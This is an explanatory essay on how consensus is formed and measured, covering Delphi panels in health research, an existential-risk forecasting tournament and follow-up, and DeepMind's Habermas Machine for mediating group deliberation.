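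Girard and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, who used similar puzzles but let people type in any number. Of the five groups of 20 people, the better-connected ones gave more correct answers. Seeing an unexpected "5" may prompt someone to check their reasoning, so even an answer without an explanation can act as a hint if the reader can verify it.

### When another round helps

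Individuals usually become more accurate in a second round as long as the group's central answer is closer to the truth than most of its members are. But if the group's answer is a mean that lies below the truth, it improves only when the people below it move up by more in total than the people above it move down. If the two movements cancel, the mean stays the same and the panel converges on an answer that is as wrong as before.

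The most dependable way to get panelists with wrong answers to change them more often than panelists with right ones is to give the panel checkable evidence that points toward the truth. RAND's students improved more when the feedback included a relevant fact than when it consisted only of the group's median and quartiles. Reasons can also help, as the results on forecasting and Best's comparison suggest, but they can persuade people of something false too. Bolger and colleagues cite research by Von Swol and Sniezek in which written reasons made people much more likely to accept advice. In Bolger and colleagues' own study, the reasons for the wrong answer were presumably more convincing on the question where most changes were for the worse.

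Larger panels are not necessarily more accurate. Boje and Murnighan (1982) compared Delphi groups of 3, 7 and 11 people and found that accuracy fell slightly with size while confidence rose, though they had at most seven groups of each size. More rounds may also add little accuracy. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a 0-to-100 scale, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and only to 9.8 after the second.

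An organizer can detect some of these problems before showing anyone feedback. A few huge guesses are visible in the first-round answers, and reporting the median keeps them from skewing the feedback. Letting people answer "I am not sure" shows how many are open to learning. A shared mistake is much harder to detect, because most people in a group can be confident and agree on the wrong answer to a tricky question, just as they would if they knew the right one.

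## Delphi panels in medicine and public health

Medicine now uses the Delphi method more than any other field. RAND researcher Khodyakov (2023) estimates that about 20,000 articles have used or discussed it, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals. Health panels help decide how to define a disease, which outcomes a trial should measure and when doctors should offer a treatment. Panelists usually rate statements instead of estimating numbers, and there is seldom a correct answer to compare the ratings with. Organizers therefore need a rule for how much agreement counts as consensus.

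### From ratings to consensus

Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 health Delphi studies published between 2018 and 2021. A typical one goes through these steps:

1. Panelists rate each statement, most often on a five-point scale such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".
2. The organizer works out what percentage chose a rating that counts as agreement, often either of the top two.
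3. If the percentage reaches a threshold, the panel has reached consensus on the statement. The most common thresholds were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49).
4. Panelists see the group's results. The organizer puts statements that fell short to another vote, rewords them or drops them. Just over half of the studies had three rounds, and about a third had two.

Suppose 20 panelists rate the statement "Doctors should offer this test to every patient over 65" on a scale of 1 to 5. Nine choose 5, six choose 4, two choose 3, two choose 2 and one chooses 1. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, 15 of the 20 agree, or 75%. The statement passes at a threshold of 70% and fails at 80%. If only a rating of 5 counts, agreement is 45% and the statement fails at both thresholds.

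Organizers often choose the threshold by custom. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* used 70%, which a research manual recommends. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* used 75%, because that was the median in a review of 100 Delphi studies. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used 85%, because the panel was small. The example statement would have passed in the first two studies and failed in the third. The length of the scale matters too. Schifano and Niederberger cite a comparison by Lange and colleagues that used a 75% threshold. A nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least, though the scales also differed in how many ratings counted as agreement.

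An organizer who sets the threshold after seeing the ratings can decide whether 75% agreement counts as consensus. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 36% of the studies reported defining consensus in advance, 3% defined it afterwards and 61% did not report the timing. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, puts the share that defined it in advance at 88.9% in one review and between 43% and 47% in three others. The reviews may differ so much because they treated studies with unclear timing differently. Schifano and Niederberger's figure would be 93% if they had counted only the studies that reported the timing. They also excluded studies with no clear definition of consensus, so their sample probably makes the field look better than it is.

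### Agreement without persuasion

In *Prioritization of public health financing, organization, and workforce transformation*, a Canadian Delphi study, the panel reached consensus on two of nine propositions in the first round, four in the second and six in the third. Panelists may have persuaded each other, but a count like this can also rise even if nobody changes their mind. The table shows how the example statement could pass at 80%.

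| Change to the study | Number who agree | Panel size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 20 | 75% |
| The organizer recruits five more known supporters | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| Two opponents leave | 15 | 18 | 83% |
| "Offer" becomes "consider offering", which satisfies the two people who chose 3 | 17 | 20 | 85% |

**Choosing the panel.** In 29% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, organizers used snowball sampling, in which people already involved suggest others. People know colleagues who think like them, so a panel can become more uniform as it grows. Schifano and Niederberger cite evidence that mixed panels agree on fewer points than uniform ones. High agreement may therefore reflect a narrow choice of panelists, though surgeons who all perform the same operation may also agree because they know it well. The size of each group also affects the result. In a panel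 of 40 doctors and ten patients, a statement can reach 80% agreement even if every patient opposes it.

**Losing dissenters.** Among the reviewed studies whose panels did not grow, the final panel was on average 19% smaller than the first, nearly twice the loss in the table's example. In many studies, the organizer invited only those who had completed the previous round, so anyone who missed one round could not return. Gargon and colleagues suspect that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave, which would exaggerate the consensus. This is plausible but hard to establish from published reports, which usually don't explain why people left. Organizers could check by comparing the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed.

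Inviting everyone to every round can also reduce dropout. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, 61% responded under this approach, compared with 46% when only previous respondents were invited. In small panels, a few absences change how many supporters a statement needs to reach the threshold. The Guatemalan panel shrank from 16 people to 11 before one returned, so a statement needed 12 supporters in the first round but only eight in the second.

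**Rewording and dropping statements.** The stroke panel's organizers revised statements that had failed to reach consensus and sent them out again. Rewording can remove a false disagreement if panelists had objected only to unclear wording. It can also weaken a statement until nobody objects, in which case the panel has agreed to a different claim. Dropping failed statements exaggerates agreement more directly. A study that starts with ten statements and drops the four that fail can report consensus on every statement it publishes.

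Many organizers also stop asking about a statement once it passes, so it gets several chances and needs to pass only once. Suppose support is close to the threshold, and small changes in mood or turnout give the statement a 40% chance of passing in any one round. If the rounds are independent, its chance of passing at least once in three rounds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Schifano and Niederberger point out that once the organizer removes a statement, nobody can tell whether the agreement would have lasted. The British study of intellectual disability handled statements that fell short better, by keeping them and reporting them as areas of divergence.

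### A simulated panel with nothing to learn

Conformity is harder to measure, because organizers rarely know why someone changed a rating. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated panels in which they could set its strength. Each simulated panelist began with random ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. After each round, the program looked for clusters of ratings within three neighboring points, and each panelist moved toward the mean of the nearest large cluster:

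new rating = C × cluster mean + (1 − C) × old rating, rounded to a whole number.

The conformity index, C, is how far panelists move toward the mean of a nearby cluster, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (everyone adopts the mean). With C at 0.5, a panelist who chose 4 and is near a cluster with a mean of 6 moves to 5.

The standard panel had 20 people, 12 questions and a conformity index of 0.5. Birko and colleagues varied one of these at a time, ran each version 1,000 times, with three rounds per run, and took the median result. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest medians for six of their nine measures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

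| Measure of consensus | 6 to 40 questions | 6 to 50 panelists | Conformity from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share giving the most popular rating | 0.004 | 0.116 | 0.429 |
| Share within the most popular three-point cluster | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| Share of pairs giving the same rating | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.480 |
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.504 |
| Share of questions with unanimous ratings | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
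| Interquartile range, relative to the scale | 0.000 | 0.396 | 0.083 |

The number of questions hardly mattered. Panel size mattered for some measures, partly because chance alone puts a larger share of a small panel on the same rating. If six people choose at random among ten ratings, at least two of them, a third of the panel, will usually pick the same one. With 50 people, the most popular rating usually attracts only about a sixth of the panel.

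Conformity had the largest effect on most measures. Since the first ratings were random, the panelists had no knowledge to share, and all the agreement they gained by conforming was manufactured. The share within a three-point cluster, which is the measure most like the usual health threshold, varied by 20 percentage points, the difference between 65% and 85% agreement. Fleiss' kappa looks more rigorous because it corrects for chance, but it was the measure most sensitive to conformity.

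The simulation cannot show how much real panelists conform, and it leaves out the reasons they give each other. Schifano and Niederberger describe some evidence of conformity from an experiment by Barrios and colleagues, in which panelists were more likely to move toward the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement than when it showed less. A statement may therefore gain support because most panelists already agree with it.

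### The Delphi on ending COVID-19 as a public health threat

Lazarus, Romero and colleagues published one of the most prominent health Delphis, *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, in *Nature* in November 2022. Four co-chairs first assembled a core group of 40 experts from 25 countries. The chairs already knew 29 of them well. Core group members then proposed people from their own professional networks, and the organizers searched the medical literature for researchers in countries not yet represented. They invited 696 people, of whom 386 from 112 countries and territories joined.

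The core group drafted statements from the published literature but did not do a formal systematic review because there were too many studies. Panelists could agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree, disagree or say that they were not qualified to respond. The organizers left those who said they were not qualified out of the percentages. They had decided in advance that 67% full or partial agreement would count as consensus.

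Three rounds took place between February and April 2022. The core group met online during this period to discuss contested points, and the organizers revised the wording in response to thousands of comments. Average agreement with the statements rose from 89% to 90% and then to 96%. Average agreement with the recommendations, which were introduced in the second round, rose from 93% to 98%. All 41 statements and 57 recommendations in the final round passed.

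Lazarus and colleagues took the rising agreement as a sign that their revisions had improved the statements, but agreement would also have risen if the revisions had made the statements easier to accept. Most of the agreement was there before anyone saw feedback, so neither persuasion nor pressure between rounds can explain much of it. The 89% agreement in the first round must have come from what the panelists already believed and how the core group had phrased the statements.

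Dropout does not explain the result either. About 82% of the panel answered the final questions on the statements. If all the nonrespondents had disagreed with every statement, average agreement would still have been 79%. Agreement with the most contested recommendation, to consider economic incentives for vaccination, would have fallen from 82% to about 66%, just short of the threshold. Its success depended more on counting "somewhat agree" as agreement, since only 57% agreed without that qualifier.

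The content of the statements also contributed to the high averages. The panel agreed unanimously that community leaders, scientists and health authorities should collaborate on messages that build trust. Few people in public health would reject that, and accepting it leaves a government with most of its decisions still to make.

Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024), in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, criticized the choice of panelists for a COVID-19 Delphi study published in *Nature*. They checked the panelists' names against the membership lists and open letters of groups that had campaigned for Zero-COVID, the policy of eliminating the virus instead of limiting its spread. They found at least 14 of the 40 core members and 73 of the 367 named panelists in these documents. Only two of the 73 had disclosed such a tie, although *Nature* requires authors to declare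 unpaid membership of advocacy organizations. Kepp and colleagues estimated that key members of these groups made up less than 1% of the scientists who had published on COVID-19. They also noted that the panel's 98 statements and recommendations never mention lockdowns, learning loss or cost-benefit analysis.

These 73 people's votes did not decide the outcome. If all of them answered the final round and supported economic incentives, removing them would lower agreement on that recommendation from 82% to about 76%. Kepp and colleagues think the true number of advocates was much higher, because many groups publish no membership list. The core group's influence is the more serious concern, since its members proposed panelists, drafted the statements and discussed the revisions. One of the three highest-ranked recommendations was that all countries adopt a "vaccines-plus" approach, which combines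 vaccination with other measures, and 41 panelists had signed a public letter calling for this approach.

Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, objected that almost none of the critics had described their own involvement with advocacy groups. In *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, one co-author declares that they signed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 letter against broad lockdowns. These affiliations don't affect the critics' count of undisclosed ties, which anyone can check against the lists.

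Lazarus and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that a truly representative panel is difficult to assemble, but argued that recruiting through several routes had reduced the bias and produced a large and diverse panel. About half of the panelists worked in or came from low- and middle-income countries. But people from 112 countries can share a view of how to handle a pandemic, particularly if a small group with that view nominated many of them. A rerun test would be better evidence than either side's argument. Another organizer could put the first-round statements to a random sample of scientists who had published on COVID-19 and see whether agreement again came to 89%.

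### The case for a recorded process

Doctors have to treat patients even when nobody has run a trial. In *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) argue that formal consensus methods matter most when evidence is new, inconsistent, limited or absent. Even with good evidence, people with opposing views may have to agree on priorities. Without a Delphi panel, a committee or a single prominent expert would often make these choices. Kepp and colleagues cite a review of guideline panels in which chairs dominated the discussion and less influential members, such as patients, contributed less than 5% of it. Delphi panels use anonymous questionnaires that give patients' and professors' ratings equal weight.

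Kepp and colleagues also cite data suggesting that consensus without a systematic review of the evidence is three to five times more likely to produce misleading advice than an evidence-based approach. This is a strong reason to review the evidence first when it exists, as it did for COVID-19, the subject of more than 500,000 articles. But the data don't show that an informal meeting would do better than a Delphi panel when there is no evidence to review. Kepp and colleagues accept that a panel based purely on opinion can then have some value as a record of what experts think.

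Gattrell and colleagues found that published consensus studies often left out how the organizers chose participants, what counted as consensus, how many people answered each round and what feedback participants saw. The later ACCORD checklist has 35 items that health researchers should report for any consensus method, including ordinary meetings. Twenty-one concern methods, and five concern results.

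The team used a Delphi to develop the checklist and took some precautions against the problems the checklist was meant to expose. It set an 80% threshold in advance, kept its steering committee off the panel, and put items through at least two rounds of voting. If an item passed in the first round and failed in the second, the team revised it and asked again. Of the 72 people who agreed to take part, 58 completed the first round and 51 the last. The steering committee still made the final decisions about which items to include and how to word them.

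ACCORD covers how researchers report their panels, not how they run them. An organizer who recruited friends and set a low threshold could still comply by describing both accurately. Kepp and colleagues therefore want organizers to avoid recruiting advocates, and want journals to reject studies with clearly stacked panels. Full reporting still lets outsiders check the work. Kepp and colleagues could count the Zero-COVID campaigners only because Lazarus and colleagues had published the names of nearly everyone on their panel.

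## Forecasters who argued for months and still disagreed

By its last round, the COVID-19 panel agreed with nearly every statement. In a forecasting tournament held the same year, from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or go extinct by 2100. They argued in teams and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, where most questions resolved within about two years. The other 89 were experts, including AI researchers and people who studied existential risk at think tanks. Neither group had a record of forecasting anything 80 years ahead. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what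 superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that policy debates already rest on unstated forecasts. The organizers wanted to put such forecasts on record, even though both groups might be wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, joined mixed teams, and finally saw another team's reasoning. They exchanged arguments mainly in writing.

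Paying for accuracy was difficult because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until that year. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had identified slow feedback as a reason ordinary tournaments work poorly for such questions. The institute therefore also offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. This did not reward conformity, because someone who thought the risk was 20% could keep that forecast and still earn credit for predicting that most others would say 1%.

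The table shows the median forecasts from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

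Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This could mean they had better judgment in general. But people often assume that others think as they do, and in a group where most forecasts are low, someone with a low forecast can score well just by making that assumption.

### Eight more weeks of argument

Perhaps the participants had not engaged enough to persuade each other. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant said that a single forecast took about 90 minutes and that feedback often came more than a week later, when they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

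*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that gave people more time and help. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

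The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved.

Even this overstates the effect of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk among governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Without a control group that received no feedback, nobody can tell how much of the convergence would have happened anyway.

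Rosenberg and colleagues considered the follow-up moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement came from poor engagement with the other side's arguments. In a final survey, each group gave much the same arguments for the other side as that side gave for itself. However, the skeptics had all forecast a risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, where they had already had months to hear the case for concern. The follow-up therefore left out superforecasters whom that case had persuaded. It shows that more time did little to reduce disagreement between committed opponents, but it is weaker evidence about people who had dropped out or skimmed the arguments.

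### Looking for the questions that divided them

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these questions had to resolve by 2030. The organizers chose 33 from about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for more detailed ones. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what risk of catastrophe they would forecast if it happened.

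The best question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
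|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, initial forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers report these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers report these abilities, the two will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Their disagreement will narrow only if testers don't report them. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning what testers report would close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point.

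Even that point depends on whose probabilities one uses. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, exactly where Yael started. This must be true of any consistent forecaster, because someone who expects new evidence to lower their forecast on average should lower it now. Rosenberg and colleagues instead used a compromise between the two participants' probabilities, about 22%. The expected narrowing arises because this compromise makes the reassuring result more likely than Yael thinks it is.

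Other questions would drive the groups further apart. The one with the largest effect was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6% if this happened and rise to about 32% if it did not. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their forecasts either way. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. So each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds.

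Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% for the median skeptic. If that happened, ten of the 22 participants would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their forecasts. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others took it as a sign that people had managed to control AI.

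### Why they did not converge

The groups started from different background views. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. In the tournament, participants who gave higher forecasts for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that general outlook mattered as well as beliefs about AI. The theorem that Bayesians who exchange probabilities end up agreeing assumes they share priors, an assumption that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls problematic.

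Events seldom correct such outlooks when the questions are so distant, and even the eventual answer may be only weak evidence of who was right. If no catastrophe occurs by 2100, the median skeptic will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88%, and the median concerned participant 80%. Someone who had trusted both equally should then favor the skeptic by only about 56% to 44%. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence for the concerned group, but there might be no survivors to score the forecasts.

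People also have little practice with such small probabilities. One reader of the tournament report pointed out that members of the public gave risk estimates a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, but nobody had measured it. One skeptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Some of the gap may therefore reflect how people turn a feeling of "very unlikely" into a number.

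The disagreement may have lasted partly because the forecasters weren't under pressure to agree. Neither project required a joint answer or made only the outliers justify themselves, as a typical Delphi does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Zurich students converged sharply without such pressure. The students barely knew the figures they were guessing, whereas many of the tournament's experts had held carefully thought-out views for years and had reasons to discount the other side's arguments.

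Social pressure can also keep two groups from agreeing. One commenter suspected that strong team identities had made participants stubborn. The cruxes about peers would fit this, since people may hesitate to leave their own side before others do. Rosenberg and colleagues thought informational influence was more likely than normative influence here, though the forecasts can't distinguish between the two.

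The lasting disagreement shows that months of exchange don't always manufacture consensus. The exchange may still have been useful, because people can learn where they differ without moving closer together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done joint research with opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they had not. About 41% gave more complicated answers, and some of them said they now knew when each side's intuition held.

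The follow-up produced some understanding of this kind. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed more about what would happen after that and when. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being. The table gives each group's median forecasts, which need not add up to 100%.

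| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' forecasts look fairly close over a thousand years. But the organizers had widened the question and extended the deadline, much as a Delphi organizer can produce agreement by rewording a statement. The groups still disagreed about this century, so a government deciding how urgently to act would get conflicting advice.

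Persistent disagreement also doesn't show that both sides reasoned well. The two groups had heard much the same arguments, yet one group's median forecast was more than 160 times the other's. If the evidence supports a particular number, at least one group was far from it.

### What the first scores show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

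Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
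| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This counts somewhat against the skeptics, whose case relied partly on AI taking a long time to become dangerous. However, the four results are not independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

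The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That advantage would probably have been smaller if the participants had converged by copying one another.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk, so the scores can't be used to judge whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

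## The Habermas Machine and other AI tools for finding common ground

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write a short text on a political question, one that a divided group will endorse. The forecasters, by contrast, never had to produce a joint answer. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 residents of the United Kingdom between January and August 2023 and published the results in *Science* in October 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

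### From five opinions to one statement

The system combines two language models. One writes candidate statements, and the other, called a reward model, predicts how each group member would rank them. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. The first model takes in all the opinions and generates 16 candidate group statements.
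3. The reward model predicts each person's ranking of the candidates from that person's opinion. The system counts these predicted rankings as ballots and keeps the winner. It runs this simulated election several times to obtain several statements.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
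6. The system generates revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Participants rank these too, and finally choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Tessler and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings by earlier participants. It gives each statement a score for each person, and the gap between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer one statement to the other:

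chance of preferring X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

With equal scores the chance is 50%, with a gap of one point it is 73%, and with a gap of two points 88%.

Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16, and there are three candidates. Statement A supports lowering it for all elections, B supports starting with local elections, and C supports keeping it at 18. The reward model predicts these rankings:

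| Predicted ranking | People |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |
| B, then C, then A | 1 |

The system uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. Three people prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins, although only one person ranks it first and it would come last if the system counted first choices. If the pairwise results run in a circle, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. Near-copies of a statement can't split its vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

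A compromise can therefore win without being anyone's favorite. Its merits as a policy count only to the extent that they affect how people would rank it or rate its quality, since Tessler and colleagues also used quality ratings to train the reward model.

### Preferred to human mediators

Tessler and colleagues tested how hard the task was by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one random member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

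The result shows that the machine was better than briefly trained amateurs at writing statements people like, but not that it was better than a professional mediator, who would also have talked with the participants. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

The critiques also improved the statements. In three samples, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a text more after working on it, so Tessler and colleagues had another 245 participants write critiques and then compare statements that incorporated the critiques with statements that didn't. They still preferred the ones that did.

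### How far opinions moved

Participants rated their own positions before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on the two sides of a question. A three-to-two split scores 20 points, a four-to-one split 60, and a unanimous group 100. In the three main samples, which had 1,692 participants, the score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

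In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points. An average rise of eight points therefore means one net switch for every five discussions, or one person in 25. The score doesn't change when people become more or less certain without switching sides.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not rise. This makes it unlikely that a second look at the question was enough to produce the convergence, although the arm was not a no-feedback control because participants saw what the others thought. The Zurich students converged after a similar exchange, but they were estimating figures they barely knew.

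The comparison can't show which part of the mediation mattered, because people in the opinion-exchange arm had no joint text to consider, no election and no critiques to write. In an exploratory analysis, members' views converged by a similar amount whether their group preferred the human mediator's statement or the machine's, which suggests that the joint text may have been enough, whoever wrote it.

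### Endorsing a text without changing one's mind

After each discussion, participants also reported whether their view had changed. In 30.1% of cases they said it had moved closer to the group's, and in 60.3% they said it had not changed. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The last two percentages add up to 126.9%, so in at least 26.9% of cases participants chose the group statement while reporting no change of view.

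Some of them may have endorsed the statement because it put their position better than they had, and others because it was compatible with several positions. Supporters and opponents of votes at 16 could all accept that young people deserve a voice and that schools should teach more about politics, yet still vote against each other in a referendum. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that an endorsement may reflect a "settled disagreement", in which people accept a statement as the result of a fair process without fully sharing the view it expresses.

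The text may also contain ideas that none of the participants proposed. In one session on compulsory voting, published with the paper, the winning statement introduced a recommendation to raise turnout without coercion. The suggestion may have been good, and people can learn from it. But a mediator that introduces new proposals does more than find existing common ground, and its choice of proposal can influence the group's final position.

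Tessler and colleagues found that participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved more toward the others' initial positions. They took this as a sign that a good statement had allowed people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, since people already inclined to move toward the group have more reason to endorse a statement that represents it.

### The text moved toward the minority, the people toward the majority

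To check whether the statements represented minorities fairly, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line between the numbers for "No, I disagree" and those for "Yes, I agree", and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. They then estimated how heavily the minority's opinions weighed in the statement's position.

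On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. If the majority's opinions were at +1 on the line and the minority's at −1, the statement would move from 0.42 to 0.28. The method is approximate, because an opinion's place on the line explains only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

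Participants' ratings moved in the opposite direction, toward the majority's position overall. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. So a minority can get more than its share of the wording while losing supporters, and someone who checked only the statements would conclude that the procedure favored dissenters.

Groups whose statements leaned more toward the majority did not move further toward it, so repeated exposure to one-sided texts probably did not cause the shift. A balanced statement can still reveal which side is larger, and people may take that side's size as evidence that it is right, or feel more comfortable joining it. The majority may also have had better reasons. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

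### A citizens' assembly as a rerun test

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and, unlike most such assemblies, heard no expert testimony. Agreement within groups rose again. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and they found some evidence of this on five questions.

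| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three. Views on Brexit did not change at all.

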